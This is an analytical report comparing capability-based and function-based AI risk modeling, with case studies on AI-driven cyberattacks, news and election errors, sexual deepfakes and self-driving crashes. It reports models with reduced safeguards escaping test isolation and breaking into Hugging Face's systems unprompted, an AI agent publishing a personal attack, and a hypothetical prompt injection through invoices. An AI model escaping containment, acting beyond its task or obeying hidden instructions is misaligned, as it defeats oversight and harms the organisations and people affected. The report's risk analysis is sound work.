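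One model can serve hospitals, banks, courts and newsrooms at the same time, so a single dangerous ability can threaten all of them. For example, the hacking tool ARTEX is a free program that uses a language model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. An FBI alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists ten sectors that attackers have targeted with it since August 2026, including finance, health care and law. A laboratory can test for the underlying ability once, while function-based analysts would have to discover the threat separately in each institution.

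Laboratories can also measure abilities before release. OpenAI had more than three weeks to prepare safeguards between its first warning about Astra and the confirmation. But testing is itself risky. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

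The strongest argument for capability-based threat modeling is that some of the worst harms may have no precedent. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers must prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence that a model could cause it. A database of past incidents cannot contain the first incident of its kind. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues seem to share the concern, as they put dangerous capabilities among the most severe AI risks. The dilemma is a good reason not to rely on incident records, but it is a weaker argument against starting from functions, which can also be analyzed before anything fails. Aircraft designers, for example, list the ways an aircraft could lose its brakes before it has ever flown.

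The method also leaves out a great deal on purpose. Shah and colleagues distinguish four sources of harm:

- Misuse: a person sets out to do harm with the AI.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It gives less attention to structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply alone. It also gives less attention to mistakes, such as an AI agent that runs a power grid overloading a line that needed maintenance and causing a power cut. The paper predicts that ordinary testing and engineering will keep such mistakes from becoming severe, as they have with human mistakes.

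This is reasonable only because the threshold for severe harm is so high. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity. OpenAI's 2025 framework set the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A diagnostic tool that contributed to 50 deaths would count as severe in a test of the claim about core functions, but would fall far below either laboratory's threshold. Most of the silent errors that worry function-based analysts are of this kind.

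### Cyberattacks as a test of the forecasts

Cybersecurity is the best test of the method's predictions, because forecasters published them before attacks rose in autumn 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. The table compares its forecast with what officials later reported.

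| Forecast in May 2025 | Stated likelihood | Reports by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | The NCSC observed "a marked rise" from September |
| AI improves existing techniques and does not create new ones | Highly likely | The NCSC found attackers exploiting only familiar weaknesses |
| AI tools let more people break into systems | Highly likely | The FBI warned that people with minimal expertise could run complex attacks |
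| Fully automated advanced attacks appear by 2027 | Unlikely | The FBI described "largely automated" attacks |

On 24 November, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-driven attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency named ARTEX and five similar tools, and said they work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run. It also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

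The forecast of more attacks was fairly likely to be right, especially because it didn't specify how many. The forecast that AI would mostly improve old techniques turned out to be right, and it was more informative because it implied that defenders should fix the flaws they already knew about.

Timing was harder to predict. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK and the US, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers began fixing flaws at record rates, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still held that position in early November, when the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, predicted a surge (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC said the rise had begun in September. The Five Eyes warning therefore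 came about three months before the rise, and officials took roughly two months to recognise it. Anyone who counts incidents can expect similar delays.

Whether the forecast about full automation failed depends on how "fully" and "advanced" are read. The FBI's notice of 5 December describes tools that automate every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of data (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). But people still choose the targets and supervise, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), and a break-in through a forgotten password is not very advanced. The forecast also did not rule out full automation, since "unlikely" on the British government's scale means roughly a 25 to 35% chance.

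Even so, the models had advanced quickly. Astra could already find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance. In early December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. Laboratories had the ability that the NCSC had not expected attackers to have by 2027, but the attacks it was seeing required much less.

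Japan has the most detailed figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within days, and the commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* counts the reports that involve unauthorised access. There were 166 in April 2026, 303 in September (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day).

The number of attacks may have risen less steeply than the number of reports, because a company and its contractor can both report the same leak, and one break-in at a cloud provider can affect many customers. The regulator's table does not record whether attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, mentions a belief that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, but this is much weaker evidence than an investigation of each one. The FBI's evidence is also incomplete, since the bureau did not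 specify which American agencies the attackers had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

In those 16 days, 22 reports of Japanese leaks each concerned more than a million people, compared with 19 in the previous six months. A breach of that size is level 4 on the MIT FutureTech scale. Storing customer records is the core function of few organisations, so if AI did cause these leaks, most of them would either count against the claim about core functions or fall outside the five institutions. The capability-based method at least pointed towards this kind of harm, which a list of core functions would probably have left out.

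### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Both supporters and critics of the method can use the NCSC's finding. Supporters can count speed and low cost as the dangerous capabilities. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so many organisations could leave a weakness unfixed for years without harm. The NCSC now warns that an attacker with AI can find a forgotten digital key in minutes. Horne likewise blamed old vulnerabilities that attackers could suddenly exploit on a huge scale.

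Critics can answer that who got hurt depended on the victims' own security, and that laboratory safeguards did little to stop the attacks. According to the NCSC, attackers combined hacking tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. OpenAI can restrict Astra, but it can't control open models that others have already released.

The attacks fit OpenAI's High level, which covers existing routes to harm, much better than its Critical level. The method therefore identified the right danger, but its main safeguard, controlling access to the most capable models, protected few of the victims.

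Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader version of the critics' argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society gradually as people found uses for them. Whether an ability does harm depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email to a company's staff may be unable to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse downstream of the model, such as in email filters. Hoffmann's finding that harm was only weakly related to capability supports their argument, although those incidents happened before the autumn of 2026.

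One reply is that the abilities available to attackers changed in 2026, while the context barely did. Companies had tolerated the same weaknesses for years and did not all become careless between August and October, but attackers could suddenly look for those weaknesses with little effort. This is a good argument against treating models as a minor influence. But attackers may have gained as much from ARTEX, which appeared in July, as from any new model. ARTEX puts a model's abilities to use, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count it as deployment.

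A more practical reply is that a handful of laboratories can change their models faster than millions of organisations can repair their networks. This argument was more convincing when only a few companies had capable models. Now that criminals can download good ones, safeguards on the leading models mostly give defenders more time. OpenAI similarly describes a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Even if a capability test cannot stop the ability from spreading, it is useful for estimating how long the window might last.

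Shah and colleagues also include safeguards outside the model. One is "societal readiness", such as using AI to repair flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, so that attackers who obtain a dangerous model still cannot do severe harm with it. The FBI's advice in December also concerned deployment, recommending that organisations isolate compromised systems automatically and have a person approve payments. Requiring a person's approval protects a core function of banks whichever model an attacker uses.

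### Estimating the whole path to harm

If harm depends on both the model and its surroundings, an analyst has to examine both. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates the probability of each. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely different sequences of events are to damage a reactor's core. For AI, the analyst traces how a system's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use could each lead to harm in society, and also works backward from possible damage to its causes.

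The bank's payment assistant shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose criminals hide instructions in invoices, hoping that the assistant will obey them and pay the wrong account. The expected number of successful thefts is

thefts per year = attempts per year × chance the assistant obeys × chance the bank's checks miss the payment

The bank has no good statistics, so it uses ranges. It expects 10 to 100 attempts a year, a 1 to 10% chance that the assistant obeys, and a 1 to 10% chance that the checks miss the payment. These numbers are invented. The low end gives 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 thefts a year, or one every thousand years. The high end gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 theft a year.

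Even a result that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand can help the bank decide what to measure. The assistant's developer can test how often the assistant obeys hidden instructions, but only the bank can test its own checks. If the bank found that its checks missed one bad payment in 1,000, the high estimate would fall to one theft in a hundred years, even with the same model.

Multiplying the chances assumes that they are independent. Criminals who know how to fool the assistant may also know how to fool the checks, so the true figure could be closer to the high end. Engineers can usually work out how often a valve or generator fails, but Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system's behaviour can change with an update or a new setting, and that it may fail in ways nobody has considered. They therefore recommend broad bands, such as factors of ten, and a written record of every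 assumption.

They also criticise current practice for testing selectively and focusing mostly on familiar dangers. They propose working systematically through a system's abilities and the areas of society it could affect. This makes the assessment much larger, and the estimates still depend on the assessors' judgement where no data exist.

### Predictions for the five institutions

Laboratories organise their frameworks by capability, so predicting the effects on particular institutions takes some extrapolation. The predictions in the table assume that AI makes it easier to break into computer systems and produce convincing fakes. They cover what attackers could do, but which function suffers depends on the attackers' aims. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals. Criminals who want money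 will attack a bank's core function, but those who want personal data may target a hospital's records without disrupting treatment.

In news media and finance, the capability-based method makes predictions close to those of the function-based method, but attributes more of the harm to outsiders. The two methods partly agree about courts, where both predict false evidence but only the function-based method predicts invented law. They differ most clearly in transport and health care, where the function-based method predicts that an institution's own AI will make a dangerous mistake and the capability-based method predicts little specific about such mistakes.

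| Institution | Predicted failure | No specific prediction about |
|---|---|---|
| News media | Outsiders use AI to publish convincing false reports faster than anyone can check them | A chatbot that garbles genuine news |
| Transport | Attackers break into a fleet's software and stop or misdirect many vehicles at once | A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian |
| Finance | Attackers break into many firms at once and take money or customer records | A model that misjudges who can repay a loan |
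| Health care | Attackers shut down hospital systems or steal patients' records | A tool that misses a disease or recommends the wrong treatment |
| Courts | Someone submits an AI-generated recording or document as genuine evidence | A lawyer or judge who relies on an invented case |

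## News media: informing the public

In a 2025 survey of 48 countries, 7% of people and 15% of those under 25 said they used an AI assistant for news every week. The function-based method predicts false reports that look like reliable news, and the capability-based method predicts convincing fakes from outsiders. Both kinds of failure are now common, but few cases have caused anyone severe harm.

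### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reported one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer news questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?"

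Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant the source did not have. They rated each criterion as no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

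Gemini pushed up the headline figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15 to 24% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue would be about 34%. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18 to 22% of answers.

Many of the errors were basic. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. In an answer about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently made up quotations from a trade union and the city council. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. This closely matches the function-based prediction, because readers get no warning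 that anything is wrong.

The percentages warrant caution. The graders worked for broadcasters that compete with AI companies for audiences and want regulators to act. The prompts also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users add such an instruction, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors.

The assistants have also changed since then. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The share with serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance, since the two rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers. The EBU and BBC do not appear to have repeated their study in 2026.

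Only journalists looking for mistakes read the answers in this study, so the answers are not incidents. But they show how often AI fails at the core function, and incident databases record few of those failures. If people asked AI assistants a million news questions a day (an invented number) and 20% of the answers had serious accuracy problems, that would be 200,000 faulty answers a day. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, reported 109 new entries of all kinds for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July. A lift calculated for news media from such records would be too high, because nearly all the minor failures at the core are missing.

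### Wrong answers about voting

A mistake about who is pope can be corrected at any time, whereas a voter who gets the election date wrong and arrives a day late cannot vote. Several groups tested chatbots on voting information before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The failure rates they reported vary widely, mostly because the groups counted different things.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation, reported one of the lower error rates. It found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but only 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark wrongly put Election Day on 4 November. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle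 With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When it also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate reached 90%.

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to identify the congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many of the errors came from websites that appeared to have used AI.

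AI companies have tried to fix the problem by connecting their chatbots to better sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a link between ChatGPT and Democracy Works, which compiles voting information with state and local officials. Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships had not prevented significant errors, though the newspaper may have collected some of its guides before OpenAI announced on 20 October that the link was live. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

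None of these tests found anyone who lost their vote. But it could happen, since two in five Americans in one survey said they had used AI to look up election information. If false dates or rules kept thousands of people from voting, the harm would probably be level 2 on the MIT FutureTech scale.

The coding is also debatable. Newspapers have long published voter guides, so when a chatbot writes a bad one, it is doing part of the press's work, and the case is coded (a). But election officials also have the job of telling people when and where to vote, and a coder who saw the guide mainly as part of that job would choose (d).

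### Errors that reached publication

In December 2024, an Apple feature that summarised phone notifications turned a BBC alert into a false report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a US health insurance executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name. After the BBC complained and other false summaries appeared, Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025. The error was easy to correct, but it put the BBC's reputation at risk even though the BBC's own alert had been accurate. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

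Newsrooms have made similar mistakes with their own tools. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The New York Times presented an AI summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that presented AI-generated text as direct quotations from a volunteer who helps maintain a software library. The article was about an AI agent that had published a personal attack on that volunteer. In both cases the person misquoted suffered most, and the harm was level 1.

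NewsBreak, a US news app, caused more tangible trouble. Atherton lists it for AI-assisted articles with false local information. According to Reuters, one described a shooting in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that never happened. Others gave the wrong times for a Colorado charity's food handouts, and the charity had to turn people away. Going without a meal is a harm, but it is level 1 unless someone became seriously ill.

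The opinion article that The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age withdrew in 2026 is harder to classify. Cath Ellis, a scholar of academic integrity, had urged students not to hand their thinking to technology. InternetUA's *Подвійні стандарти* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, explains that Ellis gave Copilot 40,000 words of earlier work, and Copilot condensed it and suggested prompts for first drafts. Her university defended this use of AI as appropriate. The newspapers' owner allows AI for early research and ideas but forbids it for writing articles, and neither Ellis nor the university had told the editors about Copilot.

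AI Incident Database's *Incident 1512* (2026) lists both newspapers and "educational communities" among those harmed, along with epistemic and journalistic integrity. Drafting an article is core work for a newspaper, so (a) fits best. A strict coder could still leave the case out because the entry mentions no false statement in the article that would have misinformed readers.

Editors take such cases seriously. After the Wall Street Journal defended an op-ed that the financier Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, asked 24 US newspapers about their rules. None of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written op-ed (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). In June 2026, two German outlets deleted articles that had used AI without disclosing it. The Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel said AI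 must not "take over the core of our work" (DW, 2026, *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal*). The editors worry mainly about credibility, but a loss of trust is hard to attribute to any one article.

### Fakes from outsiders

Some contributors are invented. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a nonexistent author and became suspicious only when the invoice carried a different name. Wired had caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way a year earlier. Such cases could be (a), because a contributor holds a role that the newspaper defines, or (b), because someone who invents an identity to get the role looks more like an attacker. Either classification supports the claim.

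Political fakes are more common and clearly belong under (b). Atherton's two roundups group 41 entries under political misinformation and influence operations. In one, an account called NoFilterNews reportedly posted AI-generated TikTok videos styled as television news about Kosovo's election. The count does not measure how often this happens. Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research, and many entries came from a search of Kosovo's local news.

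AI can also make people doubt genuine news. During the war in Iran in March 2026, Grok reportedly labelled a real video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake. Gemini and Grok also reportedly said an authentic photograph of a graveyard, taken after a strike on a school in Minab, showed an unrelated disaster. These are the AI's own errors, so they go under (a). They may matter more as fakes improve, because people who suspect a fake often ask a chatbot to check it.

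None of these records shows that a fake report caused a death or a large financial loss. Such effects are hard to trace because a voter or soldier who believes a false video has usually seen many other things that could have influenced them. Scam advertisements that imitate news broadcasts have cost people a lot of money, but they belong under finance.

### Sexual images of real people

The worst documented harms in the wider information sector are sexual and have little to do with reporting. Atherton calls synthetic sexual harm "a severe recurring category", and it has 23 entries across the two roundups. In one case, fake explicit images of girls at a school in Northern Ireland reportedly circulated among pupils. A former teacher in New Orleans allegedly made fake nude images from girls' social media photos, and someone reportedly used such images to extort a man in Kansas.

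The largest known episode involved Grok, which is built into the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate did not establish how many of the people shown had consented. But if only 1% of the images showed someone who had not consented, and each showed a different person, there would be about 30,000 victims. That would plausibly be level 3 for violations of rights, higher than any of the reporting failures above.

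These images harm people mainly by being made and shared, not by deceiving the public. Atherton points out that this damage can matter more than whether an image is authentic. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake, so more accurate journalism would not have protected her.

Whether this counts against the claim depends on which institution is meant. If it is the press, the images fall under (d) and are not counted. But incident databases often use broader categories. The OECD's incident monitor, for instance, groups media, social platforms and marketing together. Using that category while keeping "an accurate account of events" as its core function would place some of the most severe harms outside the core, and the claim would fail.

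Giving social platforms a function of their own would not solve the problem. If that function is to let people share what they make, then a platform that spreads these images causes harm by working as intended. Grok's image generator is an extra feature of X, so harm from it would go under (c). The list of functions fixed at the start includes news media but not platforms, so (d) is the consistent choice here. But a planner who relied on that list would have had no reason to think of these images.

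The capability-based method does better in principle, because anyone who lists what an image generator can do will soon think of fake nude images. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds for severe harm so high that even three million such images would probably not reach them.

### Readers who never arrive

AI can also harm the press even when its answers are correct. A reader who gets the news from a chatbot or from a summary above the search results may never visit the site that reported it, and the publisher then loses advertising revenue and possible subscribers.

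The Financial Times has seen its traffic from search fall by 25 to 30%, which the EBU and BBC cite as a sign that AI answers may be diverting readers. This figure comes from one newspaper and does not separate AI from other causes. The Pew Research Center has better evidence on whether AI answers divert readers. It tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a Google results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. The summary may not explain the whole gap, because questions that trigger one may be easier to answer without clicking.

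Some publishers lose more than others to AI news summaries. *How AI is reshaping Australian news* (Bernardone, 2026) describes a study by Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney, who examined 434 news summaries that Copilot produced from seven prompts it had itself recommended. Only about a fifth of the summaries linked to Australian media, according to *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* (Meade, 2026). Koskie expects more places to lose their local news as a result. The study counted links, not visits, so it cannot show how many readers Australian outlets lost.

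The sums could still be large. Suppose a publisher earns $20 million a year (an invented figure) from readers who arrive through search. A fall of 25 to 30% would mean an annual loss of $5 million to $6 million, which is level 3. Revenue is a supporting function, so the loss would go under (c) and count against the claim, even if a newspaper with less money employs fewer reporters and eventually informs the public less well. But a gradual loss of readers isn't really an incident, so it may not count at all.

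### How the predictions did

The table rates the harm that the evidence shows, and gives the method whose prediction for news media came closest.

| Case | Code | Level | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants' errors about the news | (a) | 1 | Function-based |
| Wrong voting information | (a), possibly (d) | 1 | Function-based |
| Apple's false alert | (a) | 1 | Function-based |
| Fabricated quotations | (a) | 1 | Function-based |
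| NewsBreak's false local information | (a) | 1 | Function-based |
| Withdrawn Sydney Morning Herald article | (a), if counted | 1 | Neither |
| Invented freelancers | (b), possibly (a) | 1 | Capability-based |
| Political fakes styled as news | (b) | 1 to 2 | Both |
| AI-made sexual images | (d) | Probably 3 | Neither |
| Lost readers and revenue | (c), if counted | Possibly 3 | Neither |

The function-based method was good at predicting what would go wrong in the press but poor at predicting where the worst harm would occur. Most of the cases concern the core function, but none of those reaches level 3, the threshold for a severe incident. The two cases that may reach it lie outside the core function.

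The scale partly explains this result, because it puts even widespread misinformation campaigns at level 2. A false report could reach level 3 only through its consequences, such as a riot in which someone died, and investigators would have to show that people acted because of the report. On this scale, cases from news media could hardly have supported the claim, however badly AI had misinformed the public.

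## Road transport: moving people without injury

For transport, the function-based method predicts a failure in which an automated vehicle does not recognise a person in its path and keeps moving. A very similar failure occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The match is poor evidence for the method because the crash came long before the prediction. But crashes involving automated cars leave detailed data that show, almost second by second, how a core function fails.

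### Tempe, 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 45 mph at night, with one Uber employee in the driver's seat.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
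|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it |
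| 1.2 | Bicycle again, fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

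The car was about 243 feet from the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact. Even within Uber's limits on how hard the system could brake, it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet, so a correct prediction at that point would have saved her.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before acting. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking.

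That left the operator, who was looking down towards her phone. She had looked that way for 34% of the time the car was moving, and had glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By the final second, events were following each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

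The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, the technical fault was fixable. The crash falls under (a), and one death makes it level 3.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It ran over her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

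Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, worked out why the car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of its findings, the car could not have predicted the first collision, but it could have made an emergency stop in place after it hit her. Instead, the system classified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over to the kerb. Most of her body was outside the lidar's view. Electrek (2024) reports that a side camera captured her feet and lower legs until the car stopped, and that the system briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

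Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash. Here, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) would class it as an unsafe control action, because the car pulled over when it should not have. An analyst who asked when pulling over could hurt someone might well have thought of a person under the car.

Cruise's dealings with regulators then did the company great damage. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the next day's meetings with officials, but Cruise did not describe it. Instead, it played a video, or tried to, and let it "speak for itself". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) complained that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging, and suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024), a safety analysis of the crash.

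ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that a law firm commissioned by Cruise found that the evidence at that point did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Federal prosecutors later charged Cruise with giving a false record to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, with intent to impede or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving the false record and agreed to pay $500,000.

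The crash goes under (a), but at level 2, because the woman survived her serious injuries. The false report doesn't get a letter, because people wrote it and no AI was involved.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Its problems in 2026 mostly involved cars driving where they should not have, usually without hitting anything.

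On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The water reportedly swept the car into a waterway. The error was in the car's response to the hazard, not its perception of it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted where and when they could drive if flooding was likely, until it had a permanent fix.

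The same month, six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated its software and resumed the trips on 25 June.

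The update did not solve the problem. Waymos entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A day later, another Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV's spokesperson called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them.

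Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide and filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no permanent remedy at the end of November. The other followed a collision at a junction where the car briefly lost sight of an officer directing traffic. Waymo had already updated the software for that recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

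Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. The company issued a recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a bus would set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now examining whether the recall's software update failed, since most of the violations it knows about happened after the update. In Austin, the school district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo by March. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said in The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". At least one violation was due to human error rather than the software, because a remote assistant employed by Waymo had wrongly told the car that it could pass.

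None of the closed-lane entries caused a collision or an injury, so they are rated level 1, even though they led to the toughest sanction Waymo faced all year. Regulators have to consider what could have happened, which the severity ratings leave out. A long run of harmless lapses can also lead an organisation to tolerate them, which sociologists call normalization of deviance. Waymo did, however, halt its freeway trips twice.

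### The ambulance in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in Austin. A Waymo on its way to collect a passenger nearby reached a blocked road and began a U-turn. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, Waymo says an ambulance appeared during the turn and the car yielded. However, the car stopped in a position that blocked the street, so the ambulance had to find another route. A police officer moved the car within about two minutes. The emergency medical service said the delay did not significantly affect patient care.

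The case is hard to classify. The convention for awkward cases is to code the task the AI was doing, which was driving, and that suggests (a). But the car injured nobody, and it obstructed the emergency services' function of getting paramedics to the wounded, which suggests (d). From the emergency services' side, an outsider's AI interfered with their core function, but (b) is for attacks, and this wasn't one. None of the four categories properly fits an institution that accidentally obstructs another.

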